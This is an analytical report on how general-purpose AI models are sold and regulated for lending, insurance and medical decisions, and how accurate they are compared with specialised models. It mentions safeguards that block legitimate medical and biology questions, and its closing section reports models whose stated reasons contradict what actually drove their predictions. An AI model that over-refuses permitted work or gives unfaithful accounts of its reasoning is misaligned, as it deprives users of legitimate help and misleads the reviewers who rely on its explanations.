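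Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its sales. It has agreed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About half is due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a note for investors. But $69.8 billion is due within twelve months of the end of September, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. As of the end of September, customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue.

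Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which can cover the first year. After that, it needs customers to keep buying more. Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that customers can cut their usage quickly, while some of Anthropic's own agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Each new kind of decision that customers use Claude for helps Anthropic use computing capacity it must pay for anyway.

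Anthropic also told investors that competition and safety could conflict. Its success depends on having the most capable models, but it warned that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research, and that it will not slow down alone. Mowshowitz, who writes widely on AI risk, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

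Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which comes to $1.7–2.3 billion. Enforcing the rules fully would put that money at risk. Not every breach is dangerous, since the commercial terms cover much besides safety.

Refusing one use of a model may affect sales to other customers. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protection. Safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead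 of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic promised customers 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Such a drop could come from more accurate filters or weaker ones.

Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. These warnings therefore show that Anthropic saw a conflict between revenue and safety, but not how often the company puts revenue ahead of safety.

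Anthropic's structure gives it some protection from shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally appoint and remove a majority of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors who want faster growth therefore cannot simply vote for it, but they can sell their shares, and the company must still pay for computing whoever controls the board.

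### OpenAI and the market in autumn 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not published a comparable prospectus, so less is known about its finances. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that investors had last valued it at $852 billion, and noted reports that its finances were weaker than Anthropic's and its shares less sought after in private sales. OpenAI has far more consumers than Anthropic, and by August over a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. It has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions, and has cut the prices it charges developers. None of this shows whether OpenAI makes or loses money on decision systems.

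*Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI has put off its own share sale, probably until next year, and describes mid-November as one of the worst moments for the AI industry in recent memory. Earlier that month, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that investors were increasingly nervous about the huge sums going into AI.

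A provider with nervous investors has reason to shift its sales towards work where customers can easily measure the savings, such as deciding claims or applications that staff used to handle. This would increase the number of consequential decisions made with general-purpose AI.

The strongest company could still raise money. On 18 November, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and sold about 956 million, raising roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much expect sales to grow well beyond today's level, and selling to programmers alone may not produce that growth.

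### Turning a general model into revenue

An AI company earns nothing from an insurer that doesn't know how to use its model, even if the model could handle insurance claims. Somebody has to connect the model to the claims system, write the system prompt and decide what the model may do. Many AI companies send their own engineers to do this at the customer's offices. The software company Palantir popularized the role under the name "forward-deployed engineer".

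These engineers could improve safety, because they see the real cases and can learn which errors matter to the insurer. They could help choose an outcome and test the system against it. But they work for the seller, and an engineer whose job is to get a system running would find it awkward to recommend leaving it off if the test results are poor. The approach is also expensive. Sellers can place engineers with each of the roughly 250 customers that spend over $10 million a year, but they won't send a team to a lender making 200 loans.

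Consulting firms extend the provider's reach. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC uses it internally and builds it into work for clients. Anthropic has committed an initial $100 million to training, technical support and joint marketing for such partners. PwC reportedly used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. An insurer would also want to know whether the faster decisions led to more or fewer losses. A consultant can check this, but it has a conflict of interest if it is paid to install the system.

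Once a system is running, the provider wants the customer to stay. Anthropic charges only 8 cents an hour, plus token fees, to run an agent on its servers. But a bank that keeps its agent's instructions, permissions and connections there has more to rebuild if it leaves. This lock-in seems limited so far. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a task best.

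Lock-in can both harm and help safety. A bank that cannot easily leave a provider has less power to punish it for poor decisions. But a provider that expects to keep a customer for ten years can recover the cost of careful testing, while one that might lose the customer at the next release may prefer to spend the money on that release.

### Where the profits may settle

The companies that develop AI models may not keep most of the profits from them. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the industry into infrastructure (chips, data centres and cloud computing), foundation models and the applications built on them. Chip companies have already earned large revenues. CNAS considers the route to profit unsettled for models and applications, and much depends on whether customers keep paying for the best model or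 switch to a cheap one that is "good enough".

If cheap models prevail, developers will have smaller profit margins to fund testing. More of the profit may then go to application companies, which sell products for a few uses and can validate each use more easily. A single dominant developer could afford the tests, but CNAS warns that a company too big to fail would weaken the government's ability to protect national security. A market split among more developers makes it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices.

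CNAS expects governments and businesses to be more cautious than consumers, who often cannot judge a product's safety and may not suffer the harm when it fails. By this reasoning, selling to banks and hospitals should encourage safer products than selling to the public. A developer can also use its models internally, where outsiders see little of what happens.

Buyers have reason to demand protection from risks they bear themselves. A bank will demand protection against defaults, data leaks and fines. It has less reason to ask how many creditworthy plumbers the model turns away, because it loses only $1,000 of profit on each and may never learn of the mistake. CNAS recommends transparency rules, clearer liability, insurance and government purchasing to give companies a reason to reduce harms that fall on others. Its analysis concerns national security and works through possible scenarios,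 so it gives reasons to expect these differences between markets but does not measure them.

### Whether generality is mainly a sales strategy

A sceptic could conclude from these economics that "general-purpose" describes a sales strategy more than a property of the software. Anthropic told investors that the ability to reason and decide is now "producible at scale and accessible on demand", and predicted that AI would transform every economic sector. No company has validated a model for every sector. The broad claim is easy to make, and it lets the seller enter a market before anyone has shown that the product works there.

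General models carry skills from one task to another. The models Yamin and colleagues tested ranked patients by urgency very well, although none was a dedicated triage product. In September Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. Even companies that sell specialised products often start from a general model. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

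Customers also keep choosing these products, and they would be unlikely to pay nine times as much for something that failed. Their choice is stronger evidence of quality when they can discover mistakes quickly. A programmer can run the code and see within minutes whether it works, so heavy spending on programming agents is good evidence that they are useful. A lender may wait two years for a default, and never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the lender keeps paying for a system, that shows the system is convenient and cheap, and perhaps that the reasons it gives sound sensible, but it is weak evidence that its decisions are accurate.

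One AI model can serve so many buyers mainly because what it learns on one task helps it with others. This transfer doesn't guarantee good decisions in each new setting, since a model can rank patients well and still make poor recommendations about their care.

Specialised sellers persist partly because they have advantages over sellers of general models. A credit-scoring company, for example, has decades of repayment records, and its customers' validation staff already know how to test a score. Its model costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer to the same application every time. The model can also stay unchanged for years, which gives a bank time to compare its forecasts with the outcomes. In the invented example, the specialist's $2 million of validation made it look expensive beside an untested rival, but a buyer that insists on evidence will see validation as part of what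 it is paying for.

Other specialists build on general models and sell knowledge of one trade. They can switch suppliers, which gives them some independence from the large providers. Forbes reported in November that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, make switching easier. These specialists still have to validate the combined product and repeat at least some of the tests whenever they change the underlying model.

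## What sellers promise, what contracts say and which rules apply

OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers are part of Frontier, its platform for building and running AI agents, launched in February 2026. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) invited businesses to "hire AI coworkers" and compared setting up an agent to taking on a new employee. The business connects the agent to its records and software, sets its permissions and gives it feedback. OpenAI wrote that effective employees know "what good decisions look like" and that Frontier gives agents the same business context. It also said that clear permissions let businesses use agents "confidently in sensitive and regulated environments". The insurer State Farm was among the first customers, and the bank BBVA had already piloted the approach.

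Most of the results in the announcement come from other kinds of work. A manufacturer cut a production-planning job from six weeks to one day, and engineers cut the time they spent tracing each hardware failure from about four hours to a few minutes. These figures measure time saved, and the announcement gives no error rate for any decision about a person. Mistakes in tracing a hardware failure also come to light much sooner than wrongly denied insurance claims.

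Epic's accuracy claim for its sepsis tool was specific enough for researchers in Michigan to test. But nobody can test whether an agent has learned what good decisions look like until the customer defines a good decision. Frontier includes tools for evaluating agents, but a bank using them would have to choose an outcome and measure it itself.

### What the usage policies require

A bank that runs a lending agent on Frontier must also follow OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 20 November. OpenAI forbids the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers any decision, transaction or other step that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services, in areas that include credit, insurance, employment, housing and medicine. An agent may therefore recommend refusing the plumber's loan,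 but a person must check the recommendation before the bank acts on it. A year earlier, the policies referred to high-stakes "decisions" rather than "actions". The new wording suits agents better, because an agent may do harm by submitting a form or moving money, even if the bank wouldn't call either step a decision.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, is more specific about the reviewer. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The bank must also tell the applicant that it used AI. For credit, these requirements apply to approvals as well as refusals, and to setting loan rates and producing credit scores.

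Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim in full or granting a public benefit. An insurer that pays 850 of every 1,000 claims in full would need people to review only the other 150. The insurer has the least incentive to catch mistakes in that group, because the customer bears the loss when the model wrongly denies a claim. It already has reason to look for wrongly paid claims, since it loses money on them. The waiver does not cover loan approvals, perhaps because a loan can ruin the borrower.

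The requirements also don't apply when a model follows a fixed rule without exercising judgment, or prepares an internal summary that is not the recommendation. Under Anthropic's policy, an agent needs no reviewer if it looks up the plumber's credit score and applies the bank's written cut-off, but it needs one if it weighs the letter about the stolen van. The exclusion for summaries is harder to defend, because if a summary leaves out the letter, the loan officer may refuse the loan without knowing the letter exists.

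Anthropic bars customers from using its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to detain, sentence or release. Courts buy predictive products such as COMPAS for these decisions.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from automating decisions that significantly harm someone's rights in areas such as employment, healthcare and finance unless a person supervises. The policy doesn't define supervision, so a bank could take it to mean checking each refusal or only watching the monthly totals.

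| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force or last modified | November 2026 | November 2026 | December 2024 |
| Role of the person | Human review | Review by a qualified person who can change the recommendation | Human supervision |
| Decisions in favour of the individual | Covered if they materially affect the person | Covered, with listed exceptions | Not covered |
| Duty in this policy to tell the person about the AI | No | Yes | No |

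The companies' terms have become more alike in some respects. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, compares OpenAI's October 2025 rule on licensed professional advice with one Anthropic announced that August. When rivals adopt similar rules, a customer has less to gain by switching to a laxer provider.

Terms can also loosen and tighten within a short time. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited its high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see, excluding business-to-business use. A bank that showed Claude's recommendations only to its own loan officers might reasonably have concluded that it was exempt. The current policy covers anyone who uses the model to make a high-risk recommendation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but for that bank the review requirement could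 be new.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong answer

The services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether an output is accurate and appropriate for its purpose. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) put the same duty on customers and mentioned "human review as appropriate", a phrase missing from the 2025 text. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that a newer agreement took effect in January 2026.

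OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, apply the same principle to individual products. Customers of ChatGPT for Financial Services remain responsible for the decisions they make with it, and people who use OpenAI's agents must supervise them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. Anthropic likewise left customers to judge whether outputs suited their use and where human review was appropriate, according to an archived version of its commercial terms.

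In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI provided its services "as is" and did not promise that outputs would be accurate or fit for a particular use. With exceptions such as gross negligence, it also capped each side's total liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. At 4.5 cents per loan file, the price calculated earlier for a Claude model, a bank processing 10,000 applications a year would pay $450. Under a cap like OpenAI's, a bank with no other spending with the seller could recover at most $450, one-twentieth of its loss on a single default. A large bank would spend more on other work and could negotiate better terms.

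The agreement also set out who pays when an outsider sues. OpenAI would defend the customer against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, and the customer would defend OpenAI against claims arising from the customer's applications. A bank would therefore have to cover the cost if rejected borrowers sued OpenAI over the bank's lending agent.

Sellers of predictive products also use disclaimers, as Upstart did for its lending model. OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation, but such a promise protects buyers more when the product is specialised. The documentation for a credit model can state which borrowers it covers, what counts as default and how accurately the model ranks borrowers. Documentation for a general-purpose model mostly explains how to use the software, so the software can match it and still assess borrowers badly.

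### A transfer of responsibility or a condition of safe use

A cynical reader would conclude that providers promote autonomy in their marketing and disclaim it in their contracts. Frontier's buyers are paying partly to save staff time, and human review reduces that saving. Suppose a loan officer who costs $40 an hour spends half an hour on each file, which comes to $20. If the officer instead spends 15 minutes checking the agent's recommendation, the bank saves about half of that. A one-minute glance saves about 97% but is less likely to catch a mistake.

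The terms also reflect what each party is able to do. OpenAI cannot check a loan file at BBVA, while BBVA knows its borrowers, employs the reviewers and decides what its agents may do. The Frontier announcement refers to human managers, permissions and boundaries. State Farm's executive described the product as a way to give employees better tools, not as software that settles claims alone. A careful buyer could read the terms and the announcement and find no contradiction.

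Both readings can be right, because a condition of safe use can also protect the seller. The stronger criticism is that the provider sets the condition without giving customers what they need to meet it. Reviewers work best when they know how often the system is wrong and in which kinds of cases. OpenAI publishes general information about what its systems can and cannot do, but a loan officer needs error rates for loans. If the provider doesn't measure them and the bank has too few defaults to measure them itself, the reviewer has to guess where to look for errors.

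### How providers monitor their customers

OpenAI's changelog shows that until October 2022 developers had to wait for approval before launching an application, and that in November 2022 the company stopped requiring them to register applications at all. It switched to a combination of automated and manual monitoring. Checking each application in advance would be a lot of work now, since OpenAI says it has worked with over a million businesses.

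All three companies monitor use. Anthropic may warn a customer who breaks its rules, or slow, suspend or end their access. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and customers may appeal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, describes automated detection and human review.

Monitoring works better for some rules than for others. If a customer asks how to make a weapon, the provider can see the problem from the request alone. But a request to assess the plumber's loan looks the same whether or not an officer will read the answer before the bank sends a refusal, so the provider would have to ask the customer. Anthropic has had a way to do this, because its archived terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about compliance.

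The policies don't include figures on how often the companies ask, or how many customers they have penalised for skipping review. Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from rule-breaking customers also counts breaches of the commercial terms, so it doesn't help answer either question. A contract can also require reviewers without ensuring that they do their job.

Providers can also grant exceptions. OpenAI may let a specific partner do something its policies otherwise prohibit, subject to safeguards and sometimes written terms. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for some government customers, and Google may make an exception where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

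### When software becomes a medical device

A seller's description of a product can also determine which law applies to it. In the United States, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intention from advertising, sales statements and the product's design, so a disclaimer in the contract doesn't necessarily keep the software from counting as one.

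Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. To qualify, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, a product must meet all four of these criteria:

- Its maker does not intend it to analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
- Its purpose is to support or advise a health professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
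- It should enable the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare follow this language closely. Users must not give it medical images or heart-monitor signals to analyse, and must exercise independent judgment "without relying primarily or solely on the output". This is sensible advice for doctors, and it also helps keep the product within the exemption. But a doctor may not be able to review the basis for a language model's recommendation, because the reasons the model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

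On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options to qualify, even when only one made medical sense. The FDA now chooses not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria. For instance, a program could suggest one approved drug for a doctor to consider. The change helps sellers of language models, because these models often give one answer. The FDA did not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

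The agency took a similar approach to software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis. The software must not analyse the image, a health professional must stay involved, and any diagnostic recommendation must be based on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines. Sellers may struggle to show that a general-purpose model trained on a vast mixture of text meets the last condition.

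The FDA still expects to regulate software for time-critical decisions, because a professional may not have time to review the reasoning, so a sepsis alarm could fall outside the exemption. The alarm's seller has to mention sepsis to find buyers, but a company selling a general assistant can let hospitals discover that use themselves.

The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as cutting unnecessary rules, but Covington does not see it as a fundamental move towards deregulation. The guidance does not address AI or tools for consumers. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so it would not apply to a chatbot that tells members of the public whether to go to hospital. OpenAI says in its general terms that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. But people ask ChatGPT Health, its consumer service, whether they need urgent care, and it missed about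 half of the emergencies in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test.

### Who is responsible under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. None of them requires a developer to test how well its model judges borrowers.

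Assessing an individual's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. The provider of a system for that purpose must manage its risks, keep records, design it for human oversight and show that it is suitably accurate. If an AI company advertises a system for assessing borrowers, that use becomes part of the system's intended purpose, and the company takes on these duties.

Suppose instead that the company advertises a general assistant, and the bank writes a system prompt that sets it up to do underwriting. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The bank would then have to meet those duties itself, even if the software were the same in both cases.

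The original provider must normally help the bank by sharing information and giving it technical access, but not if the provider has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. An AI company can therefore reduce its legal work by not mentioning lending, and reduce it further by forbidding high-risk uses. OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble claiming that they forbid the use of their AI in lending, because both allow it with human review.

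The duties for lending were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A European bank that starts using a general-purpose model for loans today will have about a year before the Act's high-risk duties apply, although data protection and consumer credit laws already do.

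### Claims that a regulator can check

American sellers also need evidence for factual claims about their products, whatever the products' legal category. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, announced in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also barred DoNotPay from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

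In April 2025 the FTC challenged Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool's model had been built for academic writing and was only 53% accurate on general text. A bank faces the same problem if a seller's accuracy figure comes from cases unlike the bank's own.

In December 2025 the agency set aside one of its AI orders, against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. That case concerned what customers might do with a tool, so the reversal doesn't imply that sellers may now invent accuracy figures.

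DoNotPay and Workado got into trouble over testable claims. Calling a product an "AI coworker" is harder to disprove, because the seller hasn't promised any level of performance on any task. A seller who makes a specific claim risks failing a test, and sometimes also becomes subject to medical device law or the AI Act's high-risk duties. But vague claims can lose sales, because a bank's validation staff will want figures before they approve a lending system.

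Sellers can get around this with a product's name. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Financial Services, a name aimed at banks and investment firms. OpenAI's terms describe the product's outputs as "for informational purposes only". An analyst could use it within those terms to summarise company reports, but a buyer can't tell from the name when use stops being informational and becomes decision-making.

### How descriptions and warnings affect users

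Khadpe and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how the description of an AI assistant affects people's responses to it. Their 260 participants used the same chat assistant, which a hidden person operated. The researchers compared it to something of low competence, such as a toddler, for some participants and to something highly competent for others. People who had expected less rated the assistant more favourably after using it. In a separate study, however, people were more eager to try assistants described as competent.

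A seller that wants new customers therefore has reason to promise competence, even if some of them are later disappointed. Disappointment can protect customers when mistakes are easy to see, as they were in those conversations. But a lender that has to wait two years to see a default may keep its high expectations for much longer. The study also didn't test whether people followed bad advice, only what they thought of the assistant.

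Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring reliance in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. In their experiment, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

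Those warnings appeared inside the answers people were reading. By contrast, a loan officer reading a recommendation will probably never see the clause that makes the bank responsible for checking outputs, because it is in a contract that the bank's lawyers read. A provider could put the warning next to the recommendation, but that would remind users of the product's limits every time they used it.

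## How accurately general-purpose models predict, compared with specialised ones

Even with a warning beside each recommendation, a loan officer needs to know how often a general-purpose model is wrong about loans, and whether an ordinary credit model would be wrong less often. Researchers have tested this by giving both kinds of model the same facts about past borrowers, patients and defendants, and comparing the predictions with what happened. The general-purpose model is usually less accurate when it makes the predictions itself. It does better when there are almost no past cases to learn from, or when it writes a specialised model to make the predictions.

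### Borrowers and hospital patients

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares three language models with LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees, using about 396,000 loans that the American online lender LendingClub made between 2007 and 2016. The researchers trained LightGBM on 80% of the loans. For the rest, they gave the language models the same 21 facts about each borrower, with no worked examples, and asked for the probability of full repayment.

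LightGBM reached an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.61 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone. The language models were small even in 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The researchers also removed job titles and addresses, which LightGBM handles badly but a language model might have used.

Larger models did no better on hospital records. *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1, with six traditional models at predicting seven outcomes for intensive care patients in Boston. Each record held more than 260 facts from the start of the patient's stay. The traditional models were trained on 6,600 patients, while the language models read each record as a written narrative, with no examples to learn from. The table gives the best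 AUC from each kind of model for five of the outcomes, in the older of the study's two datasets.

| Outcome | Best traditional model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.91 (XGBoost) | 0.87 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Stay longer than 14 days | 0.86 (logistic regression) | 0.71 (Gemini Pro) |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 0.82 (random forest) | 0.69 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 0.73 (support vector machine) | 0.65 (Gemini Flash) |
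| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 (logistic regression) | 0.52 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

Across all seven outcomes, the language models beat the traditional models only once, by a narrow margin, on a different accuracy measure for early intensive care. Adding examples to the prompt helped only slightly. All 15 language models date from 2025 or earlier and have stronger successors, but the traditional models also had room to improve because the team ran them on default settings.

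When predicting readmission, 13 of the 15 language models scored below 0.5, so they ranked patients slightly worse than chance. One possible reason is that 27% of the patients died in hospital and could not be readmitted. A model trained on the records can learn that pattern, while a language model may rank the sickest patients as most likely to return.

### Accuracy and fairness on six tasks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, measured fairness as well as accuracy. They used records of 48,842 people's incomes, 6,172 criminal defendants and 30,000 credit card customers to create six tasks, which compared groups by sex, race or age. They trained four standard kinds of traditional model and applied eight methods of reducing bias. They also gave GPT-4o-mini 16 examples in each prompt and tried eight ways of choosing or altering those examples to reduce bias.

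The traditional methods were 11% more accurate on average. They were also fairer, with a 48% smaller difference between groups in the share of people who received a favourable prediction. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with four stronger models, which have since been superseded, narrowed the accuracy gap in some cases. Given no examples, GPT-5 predicted whether people earned over $50,000 with 83.3% accuracy, close to the 84.9% of traditional models not corrected for bias. But the difference between the shares of men and women who received a favourable prediction was 26 percentage points for GPT-5 and 18 for the traditional models.

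Earlier researchers had reported better fairness from language models, and Li's team traced much of that to test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and equal numbers of each outcome. When Li's team switched from such a set to the natural mix of people, the average difference in favourable predictions between groups more than doubled. A bank should therefore ask for fairness results on a population like its own applicants.

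Fine-tuning, which means further training on the task's own data, closed most of the gap. The fine-tuned language models were significantly better than the traditional methods in 37.5% of the comparisons of predictive performance, and in none of the comparisons of fairness. Training took about an hour and cost about $8 per task and method. But a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own loans has in effect made a specialised model, and has to collect the same data as it would for any other specialised model.

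### What each kind of model learns from

A credit model gets its weights from local loans. In a logistic regression, a common form of credit model, the probability of default *p* follows from

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ,

where each *x* is a fact about the application, such as the length of the loan. Fitting the model means choosing the *b* values that make the recorded defaults and repayments as likely as possible. Each weight then reflects how much that fact mattered among this lender's borrowers, and the constant *b*₀ sets the overall level of risk to match theirs. LightGBM uses trees instead of a weighted sum, but it also learns from the lender's own outcomes.

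A prompted language model skips this step. It relies on general knowledge from its training text, such as the fact that heavy debts make default more likely, and on any examples in the prompt. This knowledge is often right about whether a factor raises or lowers the risk, but wrong about how much. In the LendingClub test, the length of the loan (36 or 60 months) was the third most influential fact for LightGBM, but it barely changed the estimates of Gemma and Qwen.

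The prompted model also has no equivalent of *b*₀ to tie its estimates to the local default rate, so they are poorly calibrated. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested GPT-4o and three smaller models, all since replaced, on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets. The typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 24 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 17 for Llama-3.1-8B. On many tasks, a model's estimates were consistently too high or too low, even when it ranked people well.

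A bank that knows which of its past borrowers defaulted can correct a model whose estimates are consistently too high or too low. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance of default for borrowers who actually default 8% of the time. A bank that rejects anyone above 10% would refuse them all and lose good business. Dividing the model's odds by about 2.9 turns the 20% into 8%, and turns an estimate of 40% into about 19%. This correction doesn't change how the model ranks borrowers by risk, so it can't fix a wrong ranking.

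Ren and colleagues also tested whether success on one task predicts success on another. GPT-4o-mini's AUC ranged from worse than chance to above 0.9. Only 19% of that variation was between datasets, and the rest was between questions about the same data. Part of the variation arose because some questions are harder for any model, but buyers still cannot assume that a model that predicts one thing well about their customers will predict another well. The model's estimates of its own accuracy were also unreliable. These results are strong evidence for validating each use separately, at least for models of that generation.

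### Tables with many columns

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, looked for the cause of these failures in Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced. They put a whole table of past cases in the prompt, along with new cases to classify, and gave the model no software tools. To check first whether Claude had memorised the data, they removed every example of one class from the prompt and asked for labels, so that any method learning only from the examples would score zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, one of breast tumours and one of irises. A bank that tests a language model on public data could therefore mistake memorisation for predictive skill.

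On the 11 datasets that they kept, Claude averaged 0.42 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the commonest class and 1 means matching the best traditional method. Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested five explanations, and four failed:

- Overlapping classes were not the main problem, because Claude still did badly when they moved the classes fully apart.
- Claude could read the table format, since it found and copied an answer column hidden among up to 60 others.
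- Rounding the numbers to fewer decimal places made no difference.
- Asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference either.

Claude's predictions got worse as the number of columns grew, while the eight traditional methods held steady or improved. With 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common class. The researchers varied the number of columns by randomly combining the original ones into a larger or smaller number of new ones, which keeps much of the information.

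With two columns of data, Claude's predictions closely matched those of methods that compare a new case with the nearest examples, but with more columns, none of 252 versions of traditional models agreed with Claude on more than 65% of cases. The result identifies a condition under which Claude fails, but not the internal cause. The experiment may exaggerate the problem for lending, because random combinations have no meaningful names and Claude could not use general knowledge as it could with a real loan file. Garnelo's company makes a competing model for tables.

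Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but this approach would still use many tokens. A table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns takes up about 16 million tokens, far more than Claude could process at once.

### Explanations that don't match the estimate

When a credit model gives the plumber a low score, the bank can list the facts that lowered it most, because the model calculates the score by adding up points for each fact. A language model's explanation is just more generated text, and nothing ensures that it matches whatever produced the estimate. The training data contain many sensible reasons for refusing loans, so the model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

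AlMarri and colleagues used SHAP to check whether the language models' explanations matched what affected their estimates. SHAP varies the facts in a loan application and measures how much the estimate changes. According to all three models' explanations, a high ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely, but high ratios sometimes raised Gemma's estimate of the chance of repayment. Many of the other explanations agreed with the SHAP results, which were approximations based on 250 loans.

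Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude to classify points in 20 simple two-column tasks and to state its rule. In six tasks, both the predictions and the rule fitted the data. In four, the predictions were mostly right but the stated rule would have given different answers, so Claude could not have been following it. In the other ten, neither the predictions nor the rule fitted the data, which doesn't show whether the two agreed.

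A mismatch between the model's explanation and the basis for its recommendation matters for the plumber because American lenders must give the actual reasons for a refusal. It also weakens human review, since an officer who reads a sensible explanation may approve a recommendation made for different and worse reasons.

### When past cases are scarce

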